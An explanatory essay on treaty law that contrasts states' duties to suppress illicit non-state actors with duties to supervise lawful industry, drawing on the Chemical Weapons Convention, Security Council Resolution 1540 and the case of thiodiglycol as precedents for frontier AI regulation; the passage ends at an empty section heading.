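# Regulating lawful industry and suppressing illicit non-state actors: two kinds of treaty duty, and what they mean for frontier AI

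## What is the difference between suppressing illicit actors and supervising lawful ones?

Treaties generally bind only states, but many exist because of what private people and companies do, including hijackers, drug traffickers and chemical manufacturers. Such a treaty obliges each state to control the people and firms within its jurisdiction through its own law. Some of these obligations require states to suppress activities that nobody may carry on, such as terrorism or making poison gas. Others require states to supervise lawful industries whose products could do great harm in the wrong hands, while letting the work continue. The difference matters for any international agreement on frontier AI because many developers of the most capable AI models are private companies doing lawful business, and the agreement's drafters will look to older treaties as precedents.

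### How a treaty reaches a private actor

International law traditionally governed relations among states, and a private person's claim could be raised internationally only if a state took it up, as *The Future of International Law Is Domestic* (2006) recounts. Human rights law and international criminal law have since extended further into domestic affairs. International criminal law in the strict sense goes furthest, because its tribunals hold individuals directly responsible. Heller (2017) reports that all modern scholars of that field consider its crimes criminal regardless of whether any state has criminalized them.

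Treaties on drug trafficking and hijacking oblige the state to create the offence, so the trafficker or hijacker breaks the state's statute rather than the treaty. The legal scholar Neil Boister explains in *Global law confronting the transnational criminal* (2017) that states treat the right to use force against individuals as a sovereign prerogative. The state is therefore always a "mediator" between the international rule and the person.

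The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the steps each state must take. A state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people, and companies or other bodies) on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and must enact penal law to that effect. It must extend that law to its nationals' acts anywhere in the world, though this clause covers only natural persons. It must also designate a National Authority, the government office that deals with the treaty's international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted. According to the OPCW, the amount of work depends on a state's constitution, its existing laws, the size of its chemical industry and whether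 it ever had a weapons programme. In a country with little industry to declare, the National Authority may be one or two people in an existing ministry.

A chemist who makes mustard gas is therefore responsible to a domestic court, while the state is responsible to the other treaty parties for passing the law that makes this an offence. Without that law, the chemist may have committed no offence that a local court can try. International inspections of private factories also depend on domestic law. OPCW inspectors enter because the state has promised them access, and the state needs a power in its own law to make the owner let them in.

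### The two duties

A suppression duty requires a state to outlaw an activity by private actors, punish it and cut off its supply. A supervisory duty requires a state to allow a private activity only on agreed conditions and to keep checking that they are met. Few treaties force a state to host an industry it does not want, so a supervisory duty usually applies only if the state lets the activity go on.

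| | Suppression duty | Supervisory duty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the activity | Unlawful for every private actor | Lawful within conditions, unlawful outside them |
| Are the actors known? | Mostly not; finding them is much of the work | Yes; they have names, addresses and sites |
| Incentive to cooperate | Little or none; they gain by hiding | Real but partial; permission to operate depends on it, while cost and trade secrets pull the other way |
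| Main tools | Criminal offences, seizure, extradition, legal assistance between states | Licences, declarations, inspection |
| Duration | A law passed once, then enforcement case by case | As long as the activity lasts, usually in yearly cycles |
| Information to an international body | Often little: texts of laws, notices of incidents | Regular data on sites, quantities and transfers |
| What counts as success | The activity stops or becomes rare | The activity continues, and checks find it within its conditions |

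In this table, a licence is official permission that an activity needs to be lawful. It comes with conditions and can be withdrawn. A declaration is a firm's regular report to its government on activities, sites or quantities, which the government often passes on to an international body.

Some rows of the table hold more firmly than others. The row on legal status follows from the definitions, while the row on incentives is a generalisation about behaviour. That generalisation is fair for criminals. Boister observes that people who traffic across borders probably study the law only to avoid it, by secrecy, corruption or coercion. Lawful firms vary more. A manufacturer that could lose its licence has good reason to file its returns, but it also has formulas to protect and may well report as little as it can. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this by requiring its inspectorate to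 avoid "undue intrusion" into permitted chemical work and to follow an annex on confidential information.

*Treaty Monitoring and Compliance in the Field of Transnational Criminal Law* (Rose 2017) examines universal treaties concluded since the Second World War on organised crime, human trafficking, terrorism, drugs, corruption and money laundering. Most had no body to check whether states carried them out. None of the fourteen universal conventions against terrorism, concluded between 1963 and 2010, created one, although states concluded them under organisations that might have done the checking, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These organisations mainly store and exchange information about incidents. Environmental treaties, by contrast, often provide for collecting figures, such as those on emissions, research permits and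 waste dumped at sea.

Rose offers several explanations and does not choose between them. One is that the treaties differ in character. The drafters of a terrorism convention respond to one or more recent attacks, define an offence, and seem to assume that the definition will not need periodic revision. An environmental treaty manages a continuing problem, and its parties need current data to adjust the rules. This explanation fits the table well, but Rose also mentions that reporting is a burden and that states may not want their criminal justice systems examined. If these are the main reasons, the limited flow of information under suppression duties is partly a political choice, and states that wanted a strong monitoring body could include one in a treaty against crime.

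The UN Convention against Corruption shows that this is possible. Its parties have reviewed one another since 2010, with two states examining each party. The reviews assess how far the state has put the treaty into effect, and they do not require companies to report bribes they have paid. Under a supervisory duty, by contrast, the information can cover individual plants.

Success is therefore harder to measure under a suppression duty. A year without seizures may mean that there were no traffickers or that nobody looked for them. Rose points out that the parties cannot assess compliance, let alone effectiveness, without some mechanism for gathering information. Supervision gives officials something definite to check. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* on vLex, a set of American rules, describe declarations and inspections as a way to provide transparency and verify that neither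 the public nor the private sector is doing anything prohibited. But routine checks start from declared sites, so police or intelligence services have to find hidden plants by other means.

### One chemical under both duties

Thiodiglycol is a dual-use chemical, with both civilian and weapons uses. Haz-Map, a database of hazardous substances, lists it as an ingredient of ball-point ink, a solvent for dyes in textile printing, an intermediate for elastomers and antioxidants, and a precursor of mustard gas. The convention sorts chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) lists thiodiglycol in Schedule 2 and mustard gas itself (sulfur mustard) in Schedule 1.

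An inspector cannot tell from a chemical alone whether the duty to suppress or the duty to supervise applies. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the copy that NTI hosts, counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception holds only as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes. A drum of thiodiglycol on its way to an ink factory is therefore a solvent, but if someone has it in order to make mustard gas, the treaty counts it as a chemical weapon even before any reaction has taken place.

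The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state to make it a crime for an individual or company to buy thiodiglycol for a group that wants to make mustard gas. The state must not allow this conduct in any place under its control, and its penal law must also cover its nationals abroad. It must give other states appropriate legal assistance. Treaties devoted wholly to crime usually go further. Van der Wilt and Paulussen (2017) describe the standard method of such treaties as a rule that a state must either surrender a suspect or prosecute him, which is meant to leave no safe country. Article VII of the convention contains no such rule.

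Suppressing illicit actors also means controlling their supplies. Australia's foreign ministry lists thiodiglycol among the chemical weapons precursors controlled by the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which exporting states align their export controls (DFAT, 2023). Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, also requires states to control such materials. These controls target traffickers, but lawful exporters must do the paperwork, so a state can hardly perform its suppression duty without dealing with lawful trade.

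The rules for the ink-chemical manufacturer start from the opposite position. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VI* page opens with each state party's right to develop, produce, trade and use toxic chemicals and their precursors for purposes the convention does not prohibit. The right belongs to the state, and the manufacturer has it only as far as domestic law grants it. The state must ensure that these chemicals serve only permitted purposes. It must also make an initial declaration within 30 days of the convention's entry into force for it, make another every year, and open the relevant plants to inspection. It must do all this without hampering economic or technological development.

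A government needs information from its firms to make its declarations, so the OPCW checklist for legislators calls for national laws that make reporting to the National Authority compulsory. States regulate their firms in different ways. India's stated reasons for its implementing law, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, propose that firms in relevant activities must register, and that the National Authority collect the data, check declarations for accuracy and coordinate the OPCW's inspections. Singapore uses licences, and the guide from Singapore Customs (2025) lists production, processing, consumption, storage, import, export and local sale among the activities they cover. Some of the convention's duties do not apply below certain quantities, but a manufacturer above them deals with the state every year even if it has done nothing wrong.

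### Nadelmann and Boister

Scholarship on treaties and private actors developed mostly around crime. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studied how norms against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals spread into international law and national criminal codes around the world. He found that they spread for two main reasons. States could not cope with cross-border crime alone or in pairs, and people held moral and emotional convictions unrelated to political or economic advantage, including religious and humanitarian beliefs, fears and prejudices. A regime's success depends on commitment, resources and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement.

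This last condition is useful beyond Nadelmann's own cases because it directs attention to the activity itself, including how visible it is and which parts of it an enforcer could target. The idea of a prohibition regime does not account for lawful producers, however. It explains why states outlaw the heroin trade, but not how they should oversee a company that makes morphine for hospitals. That oversight should not be treated as a weaker form of prohibition.

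In a 2003 article, Boister proposed "transnational criminal law" as the name of a field. *Transnational Crimes of International Concern* quotes his definition: "the indirect suppression by international law through domestic penal law of criminal activities" with actual or potential effects across borders. The treaties behind this law are called suppression conventions. In *Further reflections on the concept of transnational criminal law*, Boister writes that the system serves both to suppress transnational crime and to spread offences from the law of one or a few states into the law of others. Following Nadelmann, he also notes that a convention can cover local crime with hardly any foreign effect if the crime arouses enough moral concern abroad.

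Boister thus explains how a treaty duty reaches a defendant through a national statute, and why the state remains between the two. Supervisory duties follow much the same path, but they fall largely outside his definition because a system of licences and yearly returns is mainly administrative law. He comes closest to discussing lawful producers when he remarks that how closely states coordinate depends on the harm they perceive, balanced against factors such as "vested societal interests" in the conduct. For the ink industry, that interest is the reason for having a supervisory regime.

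Boister also warns that suppression conventions pay little attention to the rights of the accused and implicitly treat them as global outlaws. The chemical manufacturer, by contrast, gets a limit on intrusion and protection for its secrets. A government that used a suppression convention against a lawful industry would find few such safeguards in the text.

### Why one agreement can contain both

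Suppression and supervision are kinds of duty, not kinds of treaty or person. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes both. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* advises governments that Article VII calls for penal legislation and Article VI for the regulation and oversight of lawful chemical activity. A single statute can do the same. The bill described in a Hong Kong Legislative Council brief first prohibits the use, production, possession and transfer of chemical weapons, then sets out permit and notification requirements for facilities.

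Drug control has the same double character, and it is the oldest exception to the pattern Rose found. The drug treaties oblige states to punish traffickers, yet they have had a standing monitoring body, now the International Narcotics Control Board, since 1929. This is partly because the Board took over the work of League of Nations-era bodies, and partly because drugs are also medicines. The Board needs figures on international trade and medical requirements, and the treaties could not operate without them.

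The tools also overlap. Supervision needs criminal penalties, because otherwise a firm could ignore the licence, and customs officers serve both purposes. To classify a rule, it helps to ask whether the state is trying to end the activity or keep it going in good order. By this test, even a severe penalty for producing without a licence belongs to supervision.

Both duties can apply to the same company. If the ink-chemical manufacturer knowingly ships thiodiglycol to a maker of mustard gas, the sale is a crime that Article VII requires the state to punish. The state must still include the firm's remaining lawful production in its next annual declaration.

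## What does Resolution 1540 require, and whom does it target?

Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every member of the United Nations, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention binds only the states that have joined it. The resolution also covers nuclear and biological weapons as well as chemical ones. The Council's fifteen members adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which empowers the Council to make binding decisions in response to threats to the peace. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst (2004), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, point out that such decisions override a state's other international obligations.

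After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction. They also worried about manufacturers, shippers and brokers who supplied states' weapons programmes, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. In February 2004, while the Security Council was still negotiating the resolution, the Pakistani physicist A.Q. Khan confessed on television to running such a network. Because a rule against terrorists alone would have missed these suppliers, the resolution combines a suppression duty with controls on goods that ordinary companies hold.

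### The text, paragraph by paragraph

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) has twelve numbered operative paragraphs after its preamble. Paragraph 1 bars governments themselves from giving any form of support to non-State actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. This is the only main duty without a qualifying word such as "appropriate".

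Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor from developing, acquiring, manufacturing, possessing, transporting, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing these acts, or taking part in them as an accomplice. The paragraph singles out terrorist purposes, but the ban applies whatever the motive, so it also covers a broker who sells a warhead for profit.

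Paragraph 2 does not mention criminal punishment, although President Bush had asked the Council in September 2003 to call on all UN members to "criminalize" proliferation. It is hard to see how a state could enforce such a ban without criminal penalties. Even so, paragraph 2 requires less than a typical suppression convention. It does not oblige states to surrender or prosecute suspects, and it does not require them to cover their nationals' acts abroad, as Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

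Paragraph 3 is the longest. It requires domestic controls against proliferation, including controls over "related materials", which are goods and technology with weapons uses. Thiodiglycol, the mustard-gas precursor that ink makers use, can serve as an example:

- Under 3(a), the state must maintain measures to account for the chemical and secure it in production, use, storage and transport.
- Under 3(b), it must maintain physical protection, which in practice means such things as locks, fences and guards.
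- Under 3(c), its border and law enforcement officers must work to detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering.
- Under 3(d), it must control export, transit, re-export and trans-shipment (the transfer of goods between carriers on the way), as well as the financing and transport services behind them. It must set up checks on end users and punish violations with criminal or civil penalties.

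The Council framed these duties with the verb "decides". Most of the later paragraphs have weaker verbs.

| Paragraph | Verb | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides | No state support for non-State actors that seek the weapons |
| 2 | Decides | National laws against non-State actors' involvement with the weapons |
| 3 | Decides | Domestic controls over weapons, means of delivery and related materials |
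| 4 | Decides; calls upon | A committee of the Council; a first report from each state within six months |
| 5 | Decides | No change to rights and duties under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties, or to the work of the treaties' agencies |
| 6 | Recognizes; calls upon | National control lists, "when necessary" |
| 7 | Recognizes; invites | Help for states that lack laws, experience or resources |
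| 8(a)–(c) | Calls upon | Promoting the treaties and carrying them out |
| 8(d) | Calls upon | Ways to work with industry and the public and inform them of their obligations |
| 9–10 | Calls upon | Dialogue, and cooperative action against trafficking |

Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, treats the first three paragraphs as enforceable legal obligations and the rest as politically binding. Paragraph 5 also opens with "decides", but it only governs how the other duties are interpreted. Paragraph 6 does not expressly require states to draw up control lists, though a state without one would struggle to run the export controls that paragraph 3(d) requires. Governments are likewise asked, but not legally required, to inform their chemical firms about the law.

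The negotiators disagreed over some of these verbs. A December 2003 draft called on states to cooperate to prevent and "if necessary interdict" suspect shipments. According to Datan, China was the last of the five permanent members to accept the text, and did so only after "interdict" was removed. Paragraph 10 of the final text still calls for cooperative action. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that it doesn't authorize anyone to stop ships by force, because it is not worded as a decision and the action must be consistent with international law.

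### Who is a non-State actor?

A footnote defines a non-State actor, for the purpose of the resolution only, as any person or organisation that engages in activities within the resolution's scope while "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The preamble mentions people and groups on the UN's terrorism lists, but it introduces them with "such as". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst take this to show the Council's main concern, not the limit of the definition. They consider the definition wide enough to cover ordinary commercial enterprises, such as a company that transports chemical weapons without the required government authorisation. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* also describes the term as broader than "terrorist".

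Under the resolution, whether a company is a non-State actor depends on what it is doing and with whose authority, whereas in everyday speech any company is one. A contractor that builds missile parts for its government has lawful authority for that work. If it secretly sells a missile to a private broker, it is a non-State actor in making that sale.

A manufacturer with the state's authorisation therefore falls outside paragraphs 1 and 2. A plant that makes chemicals for ink is also outside them because they cover only weapons and delivery systems. The resolution does not define a chemical weapon, but if a state applies the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose, thiodiglycol made for ink does not count as one.

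The authority must also be "lawful", and the footnote does not specify whether national or international law decides this. This matters when officials take part in the trade. Datan finds it unclear whether the definition would have covered the Khan network, because the network's links with the Pakistani state were close and deliberately blurred.

It is also uncertain what counts as lawful authority. On a strict reading, people have it only if a state has granted it, for example through a licence, contract or order. On a looser reading, they have it whenever the law does not prohibit what they are doing. Suppose a group begins to culture anthrax as a weapon in a country with no law on biological weapons. On the looser reading, the group would not be a non-State actor, so paragraph 2 would not oblige the state to outlaw its work, even though countries without such laws need them most.

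This is a good reason to prefer the strict reading, which also fits the ordinary sense of acting "under" somebody's authority. The best argument for the looser reading is that people in most countries need no permit for ordinary business, so it seems odd to say they lack authority. Datan mentions a related presumption in international law, that whatever no rule prohibits is permitted, but it concerns the freedom of states, and freedom to act is different from authority to act. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst's example does not show which reading is right, since it assumes a country where the transporter needs authorisation.

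On the strict reading, a company that makes ink chemicals in a country that requires no licence for them is a non-State actor, even though it is doing nothing wrong. This hardly matters in Resolution 1540, because its bans concern weapons. But a treaty that used the same definition to ban non-State actors from making a product that is lawful in itself, such as an AI model, would outlaw every producer without a permit.

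The definition also implies that someone can have lawful authority to deal in these weapons. The draft preamble had a similar implication from January 2004, when it referred to preventing "illicit acquisition" of the weapons. The drafters dropped the phrase after the 15 April draft because, Datan explains, it would have suggested that some acquisition was licit, contrary to the disarmament aims of the weapons treaties. During the negotiations, states and observers had asked whether the resolution would legitimise possession of the weapons by selected states.

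### Controls on goods in lawful hands

Paragraph 3's controls apply to items, whoever holds them, and the paragraph does not use the term "non-State actor". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst stress that states must enforce the controls in relation to "states, industry or terrorist groups" alike. Datan notes that the word "illicit" appears in the border clause but not in the paragraph's general duty, which suggests that the other controls could extend to lawful trade. Sub-paragraph (a) also supports this reading, because it covers production, use, storage and transport, which are all part of normal commerce in chemicals.

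The company that makes thiodiglycol for ink is therefore subject to the controls of paragraph 3 but not the bans of paragraphs 1 and 2. The preamble affirms that preventing proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation, so the Council did not want to close such companies down. All four sub-paragraphs also require states to "maintain" their measures, so the duty is a continuing one. Paragraph 3 is partly a supervisory duty, if the test is whether a state is trying to end an activity or keep it in good order, even though its purpose is to keep goods away from people whom the state must suppress.

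How many firms the resolution affects depends on the meaning of "related materials". A footnote defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could help someone make or use the weapons, if they are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or appear on a national control list. Thiodiglycol qualifies because both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group list it. Manufacturing equipment can also qualify, such as the corrosion-resistant reactor vessels that the Australia Group controls. The drafters added "equipment and technology" between 16 and 19 December 2003, and Datan remarks that much of what these words cover also has civil uses.

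The drafters did not specify which arrangements are "relevant". The Australia Group had just over 30 members in 2004, and the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinate export controls in their fields, had about 40 or fewer. Pakistan objected in the Council debates that such closed groups' lists could not automatically apply to non-members. For the same reason, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst expected difficulties in carrying out the resolution.

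In practice, national governments decide which items to control. The United Nations states that the Committee set up under paragraph 4 neither requires nor endorses any control list, and that each state may adopt the lists it considers appropriate. An exporter may therefore need a licence for a piece of equipment in one country but not in another, even though both governments believe they are complying with the resolution.

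The word "appropriate" gives states more freedom. Paragraph 2 requires "appropriate effective" laws, and every part of paragraph 3 requires "appropriate effective" measures. The Stimson Center reports that many have questioned these terms because countries differ over what is appropriate, though model laws and shared practices have brought views closer together. A country with one university laboratory hardly needs the same system as a country with hundreds of chemical plants, but the vague wording makes it hard to show that a state has fallen short.

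### What the resolution leaves out

Under the resolution, a state must control exports of sensitive items and have measures to account for those items and secure them while companies make and store them. The state may choose its own method, and it has no general duty to license production. Some governments will find a production licence easiest, but a registration scheme or safety regulations might also satisfy the text.

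The resolution also does not require states to declare individual plants to an international body. Their reports under paragraph 4 cover the steps they have taken, such as passing laws, and need not identify the companies that hold listed materials or the amounts they hold. The resolution sets no quantitative thresholds, so the same wording applies to a flask and a tanker of a listed chemical, unless the list exempts small amounts or the state decides that lighter measures are appropriate for the flask.

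The resolution does not provide for inspections, so the Committee will not visit a warehouse to check whether a government enforces its inventory rules. According to the United Nations, the Committee does not investigate or prosecute alleged violations either. A Group of Experts assists the Committee, but the Stimson Center reports that the group has no agreed mandate to engage with a state unprompted.

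Under paragraph 5, the resolution does not alter the responsibilities of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the OPCW, which do part of this work. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a March 2026 training course in Uganda where officials learned how the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 complement each other. The convention provides verification, and the resolution adds national controls to keep materials from non-State actors.

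This division of labour is weakest for biological weapons. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst noted in 2004 that the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had been unable to agree on a verification mechanism. No international inspectorate therefore supplemented national controls over pathogens under Resolution 1540.

### The dispute over Council legislation

The Security Council usually acts on a particular situation, such as an invasion or a civil war. Resolution 1540 is not tied to one and applies to all states indefinitely. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst call it only the second "legislative" resolution since 1945. The first was Resolution 1373, which imposed general duties against terrorism soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

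More than thirty states outside the Council spoke at an open meeting on the draft on 22 April 2004. India accepted that the matter was urgent but objected that the Council was increasingly making law for all states. The Council would both write the rules and supervise compliance, and India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" It feared this would upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Some speakers wanted the wider UN membership to negotiate a treaty instead.

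Pakistan objected that the reference to Chapter VII, together with a phrase about combating threats "by all means", could be used to justify coercive action, including military action. The United Kingdom replied that any enforcement would need a new Council decision, and the United States and Germany gave similar assurances. Pakistan voted for the resolution on 28 April after stating its concerns. Writing a year later, Datan still found this kind of worry reasonable, because the United States and the United Kingdom had relied on an earlier resolution to justify the invasion of Iraq. But she thought it politically infeasible for anyone to interpret Resolution 1540 that way.

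Supporters replied that existing law had gaps, and Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst agree. The nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties focused on states and dealt inadequately with private actors, means of delivery and related materials. They also bound only the states that had joined them. In 2004 the UN had 191 members, but the chemical convention had 164 parties and the biological convention 151. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had about 189, but India, Pakistan and Israel were not among them.

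This reply is stronger for some weapons than for others. The Chemical Weapons Convention already required its parties to pass criminal laws covering private persons, so the chemical gap lay mainly in countries that had not joined or had not passed those laws. The nuclear gap was larger because the main promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty concern what states may transfer and receive.

The gaps explain why governments wanted a new rule, but not why the Security Council's fifteen members should have written it for every other state. Supporters justified this mostly by the need for speed. The General Assembly's negotiations on a nuclear terrorism convention support that argument, since Datan records that they took seven years and ended only in April 2005. Supporters also argued that the Council was not exactly legislating, because each state would choose its own measures. States could choose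 their measures, but the resolution still required them to act.

The procedure was open by the Council's standards, but the draft had begun as a text between the United States and the United Kingdom, and the open meeting led to few amendments. Datan adds that Resolution 1373 drew on a treaty that states had negotiated together, which gave it a political legitimacy that Resolution 1540 lacked. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst judge Council legislation by whether states continue to accept it as binding and carry it out.

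### The Committee's record

The Committee consists of the Council's fifteen members. States disagreed about its role from the start. Pakistan expected it merely to collate national reports and pass them on, while Russia wanted it to analyse them and the United Kingdom hoped it would spread good practice. The United States resisted any follow-up body and accepted the Committee only two weeks before the vote. The Council set it up for two years and has kept extending it, most recently until 30 November 2032, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

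Its main instrument is the "matrix", a table for each state in which the experts record the measures the state has taken under each duty. An X in a box means the Committee considers that the state has taken required steps or has cited specific laws or measures, but not necessarily that the state has met the obligation in full. A blank means only that nobody has supplied or found any information.

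The 1540 Committee (2025) lists comprehensive reviews of the resolution's implementation in 2009, 2016 and 2022, and the next is due by December 2027. By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report and 157 had named an official as a point of contact, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) in What's In Blue, a publication that follows the Council's work. According to a United Nations summary of a Council meeting in August 2025, eight states had never reported and 48 had drawn up national plans.

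These numbers show wide acceptance, which partly answers the complaint about Council legislation. Datan counted 112 national reports about a year after adoption, and nearly all states have since sent one, even though the Council called for reports but did not require them. But the total had already reached 185 by January 2023, so the last few countries have gone years without submitting one. A first report also requires little of a state, because it may submit one before its laws are in place.

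The contact points may be less active than their number suggests. The Stimson Center describes a survey that reached contact points in 105 states and received 34 replies. Many respondents reported difficulties or uncertainty about their role. None of these figures can show whether a national export control system stops suspicious shipments.

Political disputes have also held the Committee back. In March 2026 it had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating over that year's posts, and only six of the nine expert posts were filled. The experts' proposals need the consent of every Committee member. According to What's In Blue, the United States wants looser oversight of the experts, while Russia insists that they work under the Committee's strict direction. The UK Government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* criticises "unwarranted objections"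 that have kept the experts away from regional and thematic events. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider a technical reference guide for states, but the first one, a voluntary guide to export controls, appeared only between August 2025 and March 2026.

### Industry and the Wiesbaden process

Paragraph 8(d) leaves governments to find ways to inform industry. Germany has done this through a series of conferences now known as the Wiesbaden process. The Stimson Center dates the annual conferences from 2011, while UNODA says the first, which it organised with Germany, was in 2012. Industry associations and companies from the nuclear, chemical, biological, finance, transport and aerospace sectors took part. Regional meetings began in 2016. In 2023 Germany and UNODA held a related conference for regulators and universities on intangible transfers of technology, such as sharing designs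 or know-how.

The mix of sectors follows from paragraph 3(d), which covers finance and transport as well as goods. A bank or haulage company that never handles a weapon may still be able to spot an unusual order. In March 2026 the Committee's experts and UNODA staff met the head of trade law at the logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories. UNODA reports that DHL described mandatory screening of shipments, customers and vendors, including checks against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. This is DHL's own account, and the Committee has no means under the resolution to audit it.

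Later that month, Japan and the Philippines held a forum on export controls in Manila for officials and companies. Participants discussed semiconductors, artificial intelligence and biotechnology, and the risk of diversion as these technologies cross borders in physical and intangible form. Officials argued that a country's system should now be judged by how early it identifies risks and how thoroughly institutions have built compliance into their own procedures, as well as by its licensing procedures and control lists.

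## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention supervise a lawful industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much more exact than Resolution 1540, which leaves each government to decide how it controls lawful chemical firms. The Convention sets the quantities of chemicals above which a government must report a plant to the OPCW and above which inspectors may visit, as well as how much notice inspectors must give. Article VI outlines these requirements, and Parts VI to IX of the Verification Annex give the figures.

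### Three schedules and a fourth group

The three schedules rank chemicals roughly by how relevant they are to warfare and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons and that have little or no other use, such as mustard gas. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

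The fourth group consists of plants that make "discrete organic chemicals", which are broadly any separately identifiable carbon compounds not listed in any of the schedules. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for firms that may be inspected, explains that these plants matter because their equipment is versatile enough to make toxic chemicals. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

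| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State must declare the site above | No minimum, except for laboratories that make under 100 g a year | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine |
| OPCW may inspect above | No minimum; every declared facility | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one such chemical from one plant |
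| Activities that count | Mainly production | Production, processing and consumption | Production | Production by synthesis |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours before arrival in the country | 48 hours before arrival at the site | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest inspection, unless both sides agree to extend it | No fixed limit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Facility agreement (site-specific rules for inspections) | Required | Normal, unless the state and the OPCW agree to do without | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |

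Schedule 2 has three figures because the annex divides its chemicals into three groups. The lowest figure applies to a single incapacitating agent, the middle one to the schedule's other toxic chemicals, and the highest to precursors such as thiodiglycol. According to UK government (2025) guidance for Schedule 2 firms, the declaration thresholds are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. The OPCW therefore learns about many sites that are too small for a routine visit.

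Schedule 2 declarations cover processing and consumption as well as production, so an ink factory that uses two tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year must be declared, as must the company that made it. A factory that only uses a Schedule 3 chemical does not have to be declared, because that schedule's thresholds for individual sites apply only to production.

The annex also limits how many inspections a country's Schedule 3 and fourth-group sites can receive each year. *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, and *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, give the same formula. If a country has declared N of these sites in total, the limit is 3 + 0.05N or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 20 sites can receive four inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of them. The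 limit reaches its maximum of 20 at 340 sites, so in a country with 1,000 sites inspectors can visit at most 2 per cent a year and would need at least 50 years to visit them all.

The OPCW selects these sites at random, weighted for geographical balance and the characteristics of each site. Any firm may be visited, but the limit makes a visit least likely in the countries with the most plants. This suits governments that do not want most of the inspections, but it makes less sense if the aim is to send inspectors where the production is.

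### Where a plant needs the state's approval

The convention itself requires approval only for certain production of Schedule 1 chemicals. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI* allows these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. A whole country may hold no more than one tonne of them for these purposes at any time. Production at the following facilities needs the approval of the state:

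- a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres;
- one further facility for protective purposes, which may make up to 10 kg a year;
- other facilities that make more than 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, up to 10 kg each.

A laboratory that makes less than 100 g of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not need approval under the treaty, and its government does not have to declare it. The annex does not specify what form approval must take, so a licence or a minister's written decision could presumably be enough. By the end of March 2026, only 24 states had declared planned activities at Schedule 1 facilities for that year, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

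For Schedule 2, Schedule 3 and the fourth group, the annex requires declarations and access for inspectors but no approval. Article VI obliges a state to take the "necessary measures" to keep toxic chemicals in permitted uses, and the state decides whether those measures include licensing. Under the convention, a company may make thiodiglycol for ink without a licence. Singapore's licences and India's proposed registration scheme are therefore national ways of meeting a more general duty. Britain also has a licensing system, and the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers licensing, declarations and inspections.

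The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National Implementation Framework* (2019), a planning guide for governments, separates the treaty's requirements from the OPCW's recommendations. Governments must control declarable activities, submit declarations and receive inspectors. Making firms keep the records behind their declarations is only a "best practice", although inspectors can do little without those records. Britain legally requires firms to keep them.

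### A year at a thiodiglycol plant

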